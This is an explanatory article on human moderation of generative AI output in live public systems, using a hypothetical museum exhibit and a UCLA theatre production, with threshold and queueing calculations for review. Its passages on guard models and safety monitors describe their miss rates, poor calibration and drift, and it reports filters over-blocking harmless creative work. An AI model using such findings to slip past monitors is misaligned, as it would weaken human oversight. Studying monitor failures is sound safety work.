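# Human moderation of generative AI output in live public systems

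## What live human moderation of AI output involves

In live human moderation of AI output, people check, change or explain what a generative AI system produces while members of the public watch or take part. Generative AI is software that makes new text, speech, images or 3D objects on request. Theatre companies use it on stage, museums build it into exhibits, shops use it to take orders, and some organisations run bots that post in public. These are live public systems, which generate content during use and show it to people within seconds or minutes, so nobody can proofread it days in advance. Each piece of content, such as a sentence, a spoken line or a picture, is an output, and an output unfit to show is a misfire. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system and answers for it, and a moderator is a person who reviews or overrides outputs while the system is running.

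### The path of one output

In a hypothetical installation at a maritime museum, a wall-sized screen shows a painted harbour. Visitors draw a ship on a tablet and type a few words about it. Half a minute later, a finished painting of the ship appears in the harbour and a synthetic voice reads out a short caption. A girl draws a lopsided steamer and types "my grandpa's boat".

Her drawing and her words are the input. The installation's software adds instructions that the museum wrote in advance (paint in oils, keep the caption under forty words, never guess at the names of real people) and sends everything to the model, which returns a picture and a caption. Both then pass through an automatic filter, which is software that scores or blocks outputs without a person. If the filter lets them through, a moderator at a desk behind the gallery sees them next to the girl's drawing. This museum holds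 every output until a person approves it. The moderator presses a key, and the steamer appears on the wall in front of about thirty people.

Deployers vary this arrangement. Consumer chatbots mostly run with filters and no moderator, while some shows use a moderator and no filters. Browning, Doolan and colleagues describe one such show, a staging of the musical *Xanadu*, in *University of California Los Angeles delivers an immersive theater experience*. A person reviewed the finished images, and the team left out automated processing at that stage.

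A person can act at four points along the path, the earliest of which is the input. The moderator can reject a drawing before the model receives it, or the museum can limit what visitors are able to enter. In *CrowdForge* (2026), a live mixed-reality performance with AI-generated music, audience members voted on musical and visual settings with sliders and dropdown menus, so nobody could type a slur. These limits also greatly reduce what the audience can ask for, and a harmless request can still produce a bad output.

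The moderator reviews the finished output before it is displayed, so they no longer have to guess from the request what the system will produce. They can block a bad output without the audience noticing, unless the delay reveals that something went wrong.

During display, the moderator can blank the wall or mute the voice mid-sentence, and a host on the gallery floor can speak to the visitors, but some of them will already have seen or heard the output. Companies accept the same risk with automated checks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a careful but slow checking model that the company sometimes runs alongside delivery, so that users do not have to wait and the company can still step in if the model detects unsafe content.

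Afterwards, staff can remove the ship from the harbour, tell the family that the caption was wrong, and rewrite the museum's instructions so the error is less likely to recur. These steps are worth taking, but they don't reach the visitor who has already gone home with a photograph.

### Intercepting, correcting and reframing

Intercepting an output means stopping it before the audience sees or hears it. Suppose a visitor draws a boat with a scribbled flag, and the model turns the scribble into a recognisable extremist emblem. The moderator discards the picture, and the wall shows a fallback, which is content prepared for such moments. Here the fallback is a fishing boat that the museum's artist painted before the opening.

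Moderators correct an output by editing, regenerating or replacing it. According to the caption for the girl's steamer, ships like it were crossing the Atlantic in 1750, decades before anyone had a working steamboat. The painting is fine, so the moderator deletes only the date from the caption and approves the result.

Reframing an output means leaving it in view and changing how the audience understands it. For example, a third ship appears on the wall with its funnel growing sideways out of the hull. The host tells the children that the program imitates how ships look but has no plan for how they float, and asks what would happen to this one in a storm.

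Reframing leaves the output on display, so it suits only output that people can see without harm. A host cannot make an extremist emblem acceptable by explaining it. Intercepting is possible only before display, so a deployer who wants that option has to delay the output. Correction takes the most skill, because the moderator has to know the right version and produce it while people wait. Some moderators choose among outputs as well as vetoing them. In some improvised theatre with AI, a curator picks which of several candidate lines reaches the audience.

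### Four kinds of misfire

Harmful outputs hurt someone when they are seen or acted on, such as a slur, a sexualised picture of a real person, or instructions that would injure whoever followed them. Because the harm begins with exposure, a moderator in doubt has good reason to intercept the output before deciding whether it is harmful. The moderator also has good reason to show a fallback rather than try again with the same input, since the second output may go wrong in the same way.

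False outputs are harder to spot. A caption that gives the wrong century reads as smoothly as a correct one, so it will pass both a filter built to detect abuse and a moderator who doesn't know the subject. Catching the error takes subject knowledge or a source to check against, and time to use either. The natural response is to correct the error, or to cut the claim if nobody on duty knows the right answer. Doing this before display matters for an institution that people trust. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese science museum staff said correcting a later output could not by itself repair the damage of a factual error.

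Technically broken outputs are the easiest for anyone at the desk to recognise. A sentence stops halfway, a 3D ship's hull has a hole in it, or the voice reads punctuation marks aloud. The worst consequence is usually embarrassment, so regenerating or reframing the output is enough. The moderator also has to judge whether the fault will recur. One malformed ship is an oddity, but five in a row suggest a failure earlier in the system, and the moderator should then call a technician instead of continuing to fix individual outputs.

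The last kind of output is unsuitable only because of its audience or purpose. An accurate, well-written caption about how a crew drowned might suit an evening lecture but not a class of six-year-olds, so the moderator has to know who is in the room. Software can make similar judgments to some extent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies stricter limits to users it believes to be under 18 than to adults, on subjects including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. But that approach depends on a single user whose age the company can estimate. A display on a gallery wall has no account holder, and the children may be viewing it alongside people who came for the lecture. Often the best response is to save the output for another audience or have the model produce a milder version.

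The kinds overlap. A wrong dose in a pharmacy's public chat is both false and harmful, and the moderator should treat it as harmful, because letting it through would do far more harm than a dull replacement.

### How this differs from moderating users' posts

The AI field borrowed the term "moderation" from online communities. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a paper on generative AI products, defines moderation in those communities as detecting and restricting problematic content and the users who publish it. The standard approach, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), is for platforms to combine algorithmic detection with human review, then remove harmful content, label it or limit its spread. Much of this carries over to live public systems, but three things change.

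One difference is who produced the content. A post has an author outside the platform, and the platform can take the post down and suspend the author. When the museum's wall shows a false caption, the museum's own system wrote it and the girl only drew a boat, so there is nobody to suspend. Companies do not always accept this reasoning. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, points out that an output depends on both the user's input and a model that the company alone determines, and criticises providers for assigning all liability to the user. Whatever its merits for someone typing alone, that arrangement suits a public display badly, because most of the people looking at the wall typed nothing.

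The moderator is also the first person to see the content, which did not exist a few seconds earlier. Platforms can match an uploaded image against fingerprints of known bad ones, and they can wait for users to report a post. But a newly generated picture may not match anything on any list, and a visitor can report it only after seeing it.

The remaining difference is that many people may see an output at the same moment. A post usually gathers its viewers over hours or days, so removing it early can still prevent much of the exposure. On a stage or a livestream, the whole audience receives the output at once. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, the newsletter writer forumai describes an intuition behind platform practice, that a company should intervene more aggressively when it is pushing the content itself and when the potential audience is larger. The deployer of a live public system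 is always pushing the content, because it put up the screen, but the size of the audience varies. Thirty people in a gallery are few by a platform's standards, while a popular livestream can have a large audience.

### Why training and filters leave a remainder

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and deployers can add a guard outside the model. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the guard inspects requests before generation and, optionally, responses before delivery. According to the paper, this design leads to more refusals of legitimate requests and requires more computation.

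OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes software that checks the request before it goes to the image model, any text and pictures supplied as input, and the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. An unsafe image got through on 1.09% of prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. Ordinary users send far fewer such prompts, so these figures do not measure the failure rate in daily use. The automated grading may also contain errors.

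A deployer cannot judge from a low overall rate of unsafe images how well a filter will handle the subject of its own exhibit. For sexual content, the safeguards on the better-performing version blocked 89.1% of the prompts and let an unsafe image through on 0.52%, or about one for every 170 prompts blocked. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let an unsafe image through on 2.86%, or more than one for every four blocked.

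Filters also do worse on material that differs from their training data. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose moderation service as a filter in front of language models, and it blocked 46% of harmful medical queries. The study suggests that the service's training did not adequately cover disguised medical harm. Adding more filters does not reliably solve this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters of the kind developers use to clean training text with three guardrails that check content for a running model. The training filters missed much of what the guardrails flagged on intellectual property, privacy and politics, and one guardrail's results tended to differ from those of the other two.

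All of these tests concern harmful or forbidden content. They don't cover errors such as a wrong date in a caption or a hole in a hull, or whether a drowning is a suitable subject for the children currently in the gallery. For a museum, these problems may well be more common than harmful or forbidden content.

The deployer could set its filter to block more, but it would then lose good outputs. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* summarises an analysis of more than a thousand Reddit posts about generative AI tools. Users generally reported that the tools blocked obvious malicious content well but often blocked innocent creative work, such as violence in historical fiction. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a new guard model, acknowledges both harmful content that is missed and harmless content that is blocked, and recommends human review for high-impact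 decisions.

### What a moderator costs

Automatic generation offers speed and scale that no staff can match. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports times as short as six seconds for a low-quality image, and a total of 4 billion images a week across the company's products. If one image in a million went wrong, there would still be 4,000 bad images a week. Live generation also offers surprise, which is often why the deployer wanted it. A museum that wanted only predictable pictures of ships could have had them painted in advance.

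Human review makes the audience wait longer and requires a moderator to be present whenever the venue is open. A cautious moderator will also tend to approve an ordinary ship over a strange one.

Moderators also make mistakes, and two rates describe them. The catch rate is the share of misfires reaching the moderator that get stopped, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that get stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that the harbour wall produces 1,000 ships on a busy day, 10 of them misfires, and that the moderator has a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 2%. The moderator stops 9 misfires and lets 1 through, but also blocks about 20 of the 990 acceptable ships, so about 20 visitors see a fallback instead of their own drawing.

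Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the misfires are. Disappointing twenty visitors is justified if it keeps nine extremist emblems off the wall, but not if it only keeps off nine crooked funnels. The museum might do better to hold only some outputs for review and display the rest immediately.

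## Choosing which outputs a person must approve first

The museum with the painted harbour holds every output for a moderator to approve, but it could hold only some of them, or none. Its automatic filter could give each ship a risk score, and the moderator would review only the ships with high scores. Or the museum could show every ship immediately and have the moderator watch the wall, ready to blank it.

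If the museum holds every ship for approval, the moderator has a chance to stop any bad one, but every visitor waits and the moderator spends nearly the whole day approving harmless ships. If it holds only flagged ships, most visitors get theirs immediately, but a bad ship with a low score appears on the wall without review. A moderator who only watches causes no delay but can only shorten the time a bad ship is shown. Removing an output after ten seconds prevents most of the harm from a wrong date that would otherwise stay up all afternoon, but almost none of the harm from a slur read aloud.

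Software can also monitor answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that checks each answer sentence by sentence as it arrives and stops it once the estimated probability of harm exceeds 50%. The guard interrupted 95% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

### When review pays

To choose a policy, the museum has to compare the burden of a review with the harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that an output is a misfire, and H the harm if the audience sees it. Let c be the burden of one review, which includes the moderator's time and the audience's wait. The moderator's catch rate, r, is the share of misfires they block, and their false-block rate, f, is the share of good outputs they block. B is the loss from blocking a good output. H, B and c are all measured in units of one review, so c is 1.

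Showing an output unreviewed costs pH on average. Reviewing it costs c every time. On top of that, the moderator misses some misfires, which adds p(1 − r)H, and blocks some good outputs, which adds (1 − p)fB. Review is the cheaper choice when

pH > c + p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)fB,

which rearranges to

p > (c + fB) / (rH + fB).

The numerator is the total loss from reviewing an acceptable output, and the denominator is mostly the harm a moderator can expect to prevent by reviewing an unacceptable one.

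Suppose the moderator catches 90% of misfires and blocks 5% of good ships. Count each review as 1 unit of harm and each good ship lost as 4. If a misfire would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is 1.2 / 900.2, or about 0.13%, so review is worthwhile even for a ship with a 1 in 750 chance of being bad. If a misfire would do only 20 units, the threshold is 1.2 / 18.2, or about 6.6%, and most ships can go up without review.

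At these rates, on the busy day with 1,000 ships and 10 misfires, the filter flags 100 ships, including 8 of the misfires. The table shows the day's total cost under each policy, excluding the watcher's wages and assuming the watcher always arrives too late to prevent any harm.

| Policy | Cost if H = 20 | Cost if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything, with a person watching | 200 | 10,000 |
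| Hold everything | 1,218 | 2,198 |
| Hold the 100 flagged ships, show the rest | 174 | 2,918 |
| Block the 100 flagged ships, hold the rest | 1,452 | 1,648 |

When misfires are mild, such as crooked funnels, holding only the flagged ships for approval is cheapest, and holding every ship costs seven times as much. When misfires are extremist emblems, holding every ship is better than holding only the flagged ones, because the filter missed two misfires among 900 ships, or 0.22%, which is above the 0.13% threshold.

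The last row of the table comes from medicine, where doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to test a patient before treating. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, set out two limits that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1980. Below the lower limit, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. If blocking takes the place of treatment and a misfire takes the place of disease, the lower limit is exactly the threshold above. The upper limit becomes

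p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − r)H),

and beyond it the museum does better to show a fallback without asking the moderator at all. With the same numbers, that happens at 2.7% for the serious harm and 48% for the mild one. The 2.7% looks oddly low, but a moderator who misses one emblem in ten leaves an average of 100 units of harm behind for every emblem reviewed, while a needless fallback costs 4. A museum that values a child's lost drawing more highly should raise B, and the limit rises with it.

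Nobody can look up H or B, but research on doctors suggests caution about skipping the arithmetic and picking a cut-off by feel. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of when doctors start treating suspected tuberculosis. Most doctors would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, whereas calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at 2% to 3%. One explanation in the review is that doctors mind a death caused by their own treatment more than one caused by untreated disease. Another is that the formula may leave out things that doctors rightly care about. Even so, the tenfold gap is a good reason to write down H and B separately, so that colleagues can argue about them.

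### When moderators cannot review everything

The threshold applies when a moderator is free, but on a busy Saturday more ships may pass it than one person can review. The museum must then show or block the rest without review. Showing a ship has a lower expected loss than blocking it as long as p is below B / (B + H), which is 0.4% for the serious harm and 17% for the mild one. The value of a review is how much it reduces the expected loss compared with the better of those two choices, and the moderator should start with the ships where that reduction is largest per minute of review.

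The ships most worth reviewing first are often not the ones most likely to be bad. If one ship has a 0.3% chance of being an extremist emblem and another has a 10% chance of having a crooked funnel, reviewing the first saves 1.5 units and reviewing the second saves 0.6, even though the second is about 30 times more likely to be wrong.

Raising c has much the same effect, and c is higher when other ships are waiting because each minute of the moderator's time is then more valuable. If c goes from 1 to 2, the thresholds rise to 0.24% and 12%, so the possible emblem still gets a review but the possible funnel no longer does.

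A deployer can send fewer outputs for human approval as the backlog grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, modelled a language model that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. They proved that the best policy also weighs the delay each referral will cause later questions, and so refers fewer as the queue grows. Social platforms typically use a cruder rule, according to Lykouris and Weng (2024) in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They remove posts above one fixed score, keep posts below another and send everything in between to people, however many reviewers are on shift. Lykouris and Weng also object to using average risk alone, because two types of post can have the same average harmfulness, and human review is more useful for the type whose individual posts vary widely around it.

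### Rejecting and deferring

The threshold rule belongs to an old line of research on systems that can decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and shows how the error rate falls as the system rejects more. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the usual version, in which a system with a constant penalty c for rejecting should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. The museum's rule reduces to this one when the moderator never errs and the penalty for a misfire is 1, because the threshold for p is then c.

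Real reviewers make mistakes, and they make more on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) coined the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* for a version that accounts for this. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The older approach would pass all such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's guess. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches coincide when the human's expected loss is the same on every case, so the older approach is a special case of learning to defer.

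For the museum, r should therefore depend on the kind of misfire. If the moderator on duty knows little about ships and catches only a fifth of wrong dates, the threshold for sending that person a doubtful date rises from 6.6% to 29% at H = 20. Below 29%, the review mostly takes up time and loses good captions. It would be a better use of the time to have the model cut the date, or to send the caption to somebody who knows steamships.

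To make the fewest errors, a system should defer to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag use a constructed example to show that training the classifier first, then comparing its reliability with an estimate of the expert's, can fail. A simple classifier trained on everything spreads its limited ability over all the cases, including those the expert would have handled perfectly. They therefore train the classifier and the deferral decision together, so that the classifier can specialize in the cases the expert finds hard. Few museums can retrain a commercial filter, but any museum can record which kinds of error its moderators catch and use that record to decide which outputs to send them.

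### Language models that pass cases to people

With language models, deferral can have more stages. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) had a small model answer first, passed uncertain answers to a larger model, and sent any that remained uncertain to a person. On general and medical questions, this was usually more accurate than a single model, and it cost less.

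A developer might also ask the language model itself when to call a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including whether crowd workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic. Chow's rule is again the right policy. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking a person, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. A deployer who swapped one for the other would send moderators a very different number of cases without changing any other setting.

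Stating the cost ratio in the prompt helped some models. GPT-5-mini went from 65% correct escalation decisions to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model barely improved until it had both the cost ratio and time to reason. After the researchers trained the Qwen model to calculate the expected cost step by step, it made almost no mistakes as long as the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, the model generated its own estimate and its score dropped to about 84%, so the remaining difficulty was estimating the prediction's accuracy.

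How much human review a confidence score can save depends on how many errors the deployer will accept. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* made errors on 17.2% of all cases, but on only 5.5% of the half it was most confident about. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) studied models that mark students' answers. In the best runs, only about 11% to 20% of answers could skip human review if no more than 5% of the automatic marks were allowed to be wrong.

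*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a more generous split. Its system sorted a model's answers into high, medium and low confidence and delivered the high-confidence group, 35% to 43% of queries, without review. That group contained only 9% of all the errors, but 10% to 12% of its answers were wrong. With the museum's costs, that exceeds even the 6.6% limit for mild misfires.

### Why a badly calibrated score breaks the rule

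The rule compares p with a threshold, and the museum's only estimate of p is the filter's score. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 ships scoring 5% are misfires. Suppose the filter scores a group of ships at 0.1%, but 1% of them are extremist emblems. Because the score is below the 0.13% threshold, the museum displays the ships unreviewed at an average cost of 10 units each, when a review would have reduced that to 2.2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the expected cost grows with the size of a constant bias in either direction. In their tests, 66% of the combinations of model and condition were overconfident.

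A system can also send moderators more outputs than they can review. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that looked very accurate on the cases it handled without a person. But its confidence scores were unstable, so they were high for only a small set of easy cases, and most of the others would have gone to a person.

Guard models' confidence scores have often been unreliable. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for models' responses, and several guards put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. On requests written to defeat safeguards, one guard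 classified very well but had a calibration error of 34.9%. There has been some progress since. *Safety Reconstructed* introduced a guard that averaged 8.75%, but found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, had less reliable confidence scores and made more errors at over 90% confidence.

Even 8.75% is little guide to the scores that matter most, because a benchmark average mostly reflects other scores. For serious harm, the museum needs to know whether a score of 0.1% corresponds to an actual rate of 0.1%. At that rate, staff would have to check several thousand ships to find a handful of misfires.

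Calibration can also get worse after opening day. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated how a safety classifier performs when an update to the underlying model slightly shifts the internal representations the classifier reads. Calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9%, and at the largest shift the high-confidence predictions were right only 36% of the time. The museum might not notice, because a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody supplies the true labels (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026).

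Selective review makes this worse, because the moderator labels only what the filter sends. If the filter wrongly treats pictures of flags as safe, nobody reviews them and the mistake goes undetected. In simulations by Saketos and colleagues, a system that relied on running averages could overestimate its accuracy on a group of questions early on and stop sending them to experts. Their own method uses a pessimistic estimate for each group until experts have checked enough of it. Taking the model's scores at face value did little harm on mathematics questions, where agreement among its answers was a fair guide to whether they were right. On medical exam questions, where agreement was almost uninformative, using the scores this way led to 20 to 65 times the excess loss of their best learning method.

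One inexpensive repair is to have people check a random sample of what the filter lets through, then rescale its scores to fit the results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that a standard rescaling lowered calibration error for every model it tested. The rescaling changed none of the models' verdicts, so a filter that confuses flags with emblems will still confuse them. Another inexpensive repair is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of output. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and got better results on satellite-type images with one threshold per class.

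Inaccurate scores are less of a problem for a museum that always reviews the fifty highest-scoring ships, because the scores only need to put the ships in the right order. If the museum also weighs emblems against funnels, it has to multiply the probability p by the harm H, so the size of each score matters too. Where the harm is serious and nobody can vouch for the scores, it is safer to decide which outputs to hold using something staff can see for themselves, such as which gallery the screen is in.

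### What museum staff reported

Some museums seem to have arrived at this on their own. Meng and colleagues interviewed 23 people who worked in Chinese science museums, including curators, directors and digital media researchers, once a year from 2023 to 2026. A single interviewer asked the same core questions in each interview, which lasted about an hour. The group shrank to 22, then 21, then 19.

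In 2023 the participants publicly opposed putting generative AI into exhibits. They worried about cost and about crashes, which they had already experienced with their touchscreens. Their main concern was authority, because visitors take a museum label as a claim that the institution and the scholars behind it stand by. "If AI writes it, who is accountable for every sentence?" one collection researcher asked. In terms of the threshold rule, these staff were arguing that H is large for any false statement on a museum wall, whatever the subject.

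By 2024 some museums were running trials. In one exhibit, children dragged pictures of artefacts onto a timeline and the system wrote a note for each combination. There were too many combinations for staff to write the notes in advance. The errors staff had feared also occurred. One participant described a system that called a 1987 installation an early pioneer's homage to Pop Art, which she considered academically untenable. She concluded that a person had to review everything.

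Waiting was a bigger problem than they had expected. One participant said that visitors who touched the screen waited three to five seconds for a response, and that adults put up with it while children walked away. That wait was for the model alone, and a moderator's review would have added to it. So c can be high in a children's gallery even if the moderator is quick, and if a museum holds every output there for review, the children may leave before they see any. A year later the same participant said that the delay was much less of a problem, and several others credited faster computing.

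In 2025, study participants described checking some outputs more strictly than others, depending on who would see them, where the screen was, and the consequences of a mistake. This is roughly what the threshold rule recommends, except that participants considered audience and location instead of H and did not use a risk score. One participant said their team had gradually worked out where to use AI, how much to use it, and who takes over afterwards. The study does not report how many mistakes reached visitors under these arrangements, so it cannot show that varying the strictness of review works better than reviewing everything or nothing.

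All of this comes from interviews with staff. The researchers did not watch the exhibits, collect logs, or measure delays or errors. Resistance may have fallen partly because both collection researchers had left by 2025, including the one who had asked about accountability. Being interviewed about AI every year may also have encouraged people to tell a story of progress.

### Setting limits before generation

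In 2026 one participant said that the work sometimes felt less like curating an installation than like picking the best of several AI-generated options. Meng and colleagues build on this single remark to argue that a moderator who edits or vetoes finished outputs can only react to what the model has already generated. The edit may also come too late when the output appears live in response to a visitor's touch. They conclude that curators should do more of their work before the gallery opens, deciding which sources the system may use, which inferences it must not draw, what suits each audience and what appears when generation fails. They also recommend that curators decide whose request counts when two visitors touch the screen at once, and that curators be able to preview difficult cases.

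At the harbour wall, a curator might allow dates only from the museum's catalogue, exclude drownings from the output during school hours and choose the fallback ships. These limits lower p for every output, including those no moderator sees, without making visitors wait longer. The interviews give this a little support, since participants in 2025 said that restricting a system to a specialist knowledge base had partly controlled its false statements.

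Meng and colleagues sketch an interface through which curators without technical training could set these limits, but they have not built or evaluated it. The timeline exhibit suggests where it might struggle. The exhibit was appealing because nobody could write a note for every combination of artefacts, but a curator trying to foresee what could go wrong faces just as many combinations. Limits also block good outputs, and these losses are harder to notice than a moderator's mistakes because the blocked captions are never generated for anyone to see.

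## Fitting review into the time available

A visitor to the harbour museum waits while the model paints the ship, while the painting sits in the moderator's queue, and while the moderator looks at it. The moderator may need only a few seconds, but the wait in the queue can be much longer, depending mostly on how many paintings are finished at about the same time. In a theatre, where the whole audience draws during the same song, most of the paintings may be finished together.

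### A sketch's path through *Xanadu*

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had to plan for such a rush when it staged *Xanadu*, a musical about a Greek muse, in May 2025. Browning and colleagues, who built the cloud system, report seven performances and about 500 audience members in all, with up to 65 people making images at once. The audience sat on stage among seven LED screens. *AI as intermediary in modern-day ritual* (Winick, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written by the production team, describes groups of about eight people, each with its own screen, muse and two performers as guides. Using their phones as brushes, the groups drew a background for their muse, then a pose, then objects to put around her. People drew the backgrounds in pairs, so a full house would produce about 33 background sketches.

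When one pair draws a beach, a web app sends the movements of their phones to a game engine, which draws the lines on the screen. Local computers export the finished sketch to cloud storage, and a message about it joins a queue. A small program sorts the messages into separate queues by drawing task, so a backlog of 3D objects cannot hold up the backgrounds.

Next, a vision-language model, which writes text about pictures, describes the beach. A diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, combines this description with the sketch and a reference picture from the show's designers. To save time, it makes a small image, which a larger model turns into a sharper, wider version. Software adds the muse near the bottom edge and saves the result. The local computers fetch it, a moderator reviews it, and the game engine puts it on the LED screen. For object sketches, another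 model first turns the picture into a 3D shape.

The team required a mean round trip of under two minutes. Winick and colleagues report that the process took 30 to 60 seconds from sketch to display, including the moderator's review. But the models alone took an average of 20 to 30 seconds for backgrounds and objects and 40 to 60 seconds for poses, so a slow pose would have taken the whole minute before anyone looked at it. *Xanadu* (Boussema, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 30 to 60 seconds for generation alone. Winick and colleagues' figure is probably rough, and it gives little idea of how long moderators spent on each image.

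Browning and colleagues left out automated checks on the finished images because they trusted the moderator to catch problems before the images reached the screens. For the next version, they plan to add Amazon's guardrails and object-detection software while keeping the human review. Their original choice was reasonable for seven performances, since no standard filter can detect whether an image suits a 1980s roller disco. But it meant that the only check on a finished image was a moderator who might be tired or hurried.

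Winick and colleagues write that a moderator could intercept a misfire, and that performers explained the remaining oddities as part of the story. Neither they nor Browning and colleagues report how many images moderators intercepted, how many moderators were on duty or how long each review took. The production shows that a team can fit a human check into a live scene, but we can't tell from the published accounts how much the check caught.

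The *Xanadu* team had planned to score the audience's dancing with body-tracking cameras, which performed well in tests with small groups but got worse with larger crowds, so during the run a person judged the dancing by eye. Moderation can also fail as crowds grow, because someone who keeps up easily with five sketches at a rehearsal may fall two minutes behind with 33. The team held weekly playtests and also invited audiences to dress rehearsals to help the actors adapt, according to the Daily Bruin's *‘Xanadu’ blends technology, performance arts to craft interactive experience* (2025). A full rehearsal is also a good time to measure the moderator's queue.

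### When 33 images arrive together

All the numbers in this example are invented except the 33 sketches. Each image takes 60 seconds to generate, all 33 finish together, and a moderator needs 4 seconds to review each one. The first image clears review after 4 seconds and the last after 132, so the average is 68 seconds. With the 60 seconds of generation, the average total is 128 seconds, which is over UCLA's limit even though the moderator spends only 4 seconds on each image. In general, if n images arrive together and each takes s seconds to review, one moderator adds an average of s(n + 1)/2 seconds.

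| Moderators | Mean total time | Time for the last image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 seconds | 192 seconds |
| 2 | 95 seconds | 128 seconds |
| 3 | 84 seconds | 104 seconds |

A second moderator saves 33 seconds on average, and a third saves only 11 more. But with two moderators the last pair still waits more than two minutes, so a theatre that wants everyone's picture up before the song ends needs three. It needs all three only for the drawing scene. The surge of requests that Browning and colleagues had to handle lasted 15 minutes, and with some training, a stage manager or an usher could help for about that long.

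A single moderator could also bring the mean just under two minutes by spending 3.5 seconds on each image, at the risk of missing more misfires. Changing when the images arrive would be safer. UCLA had eight model servers for each task. If each server handled one sketch at a time and took 25 seconds, the images would arrive in batches of eight. The average generation time would be about 64 seconds, slightly longer than before, but the mean total would fall from 128 seconds to 93 because the moderator could start after 25 seconds instead of 60 and would never run out of images to review.

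The order of review also affects how long images wait. Suppose 30 of the images are plainly fine and take 2 seconds each, while 3 are doubtful and take 24 seconds each. The total work is still 132 seconds. If the doubtful images come first, the average image waits 98 seconds to clear review. If the moderator sets them aside until the end, the average drops to 38 seconds. A review screen should therefore have a "later" button next to "approve" and "block".

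### Why a busy moderator falls behind

Visitors to a museum mostly arrive in a trickle, and what matters then is utilisation, the share of the time that the moderators are busy:

ρ = λs / m

Here λ is the number of outputs arriving per second, s is the review time in seconds and m is the number of moderators. If 12 ships a minute reach one moderator who spends 4 seconds on each, utilisation is 80%.

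It may seem that a moderator who is free for a fifth of the day should keep nobody waiting. But ships arrive unevenly, and the moderator cannot use a quiet minute to review ships that visitors have not drawn yet. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts. For one moderator, with random arrivals and widely varying review times (exponentially distributed, in the standard model), it is

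W = ρs / (1 − ρ).

With 4-second reviews, the average wait is 4 seconds at 50% utilisation, 16 seconds at 80%, 36 at 90% and 76 at 95%. Only about two more ships a minute raise utilisation from 80% to 95%, but they make the wait nearly five times as long, because the denominator, which represents the moderator's spare time, shrinks. Suppose a school group leaves six extra ships in the queue. At 80% utilisation, the moderator can review three more ships a minute than arrive, so the backlog clears in about two minutes. At 95%, the surplus is three-quarters of a ship a minute, so the same backlog takes eight minutes to clear, and another group may arrive before then.

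At or above 100% utilisation, the queue never settles at a stable length. With 16 ships a minute against a capacity of 15, the moderator is 60 ships, or four minutes, behind after an hour. A museum that wants an average wait under ten seconds has to keep utilisation below about 71%, which leaves the moderator idle for more than a quarter of the time. Filling that time with other duties would lengthen the queue again.

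Two galleries with one moderator each can shorten waits by sharing a queue. When the moderators are busy 90% of the time, ships wait an average of 36 seconds with separate queues but about 17 seconds with a shared one, because neither moderator sits idle while ships wait for the other.

### Text that appears as the model writes it

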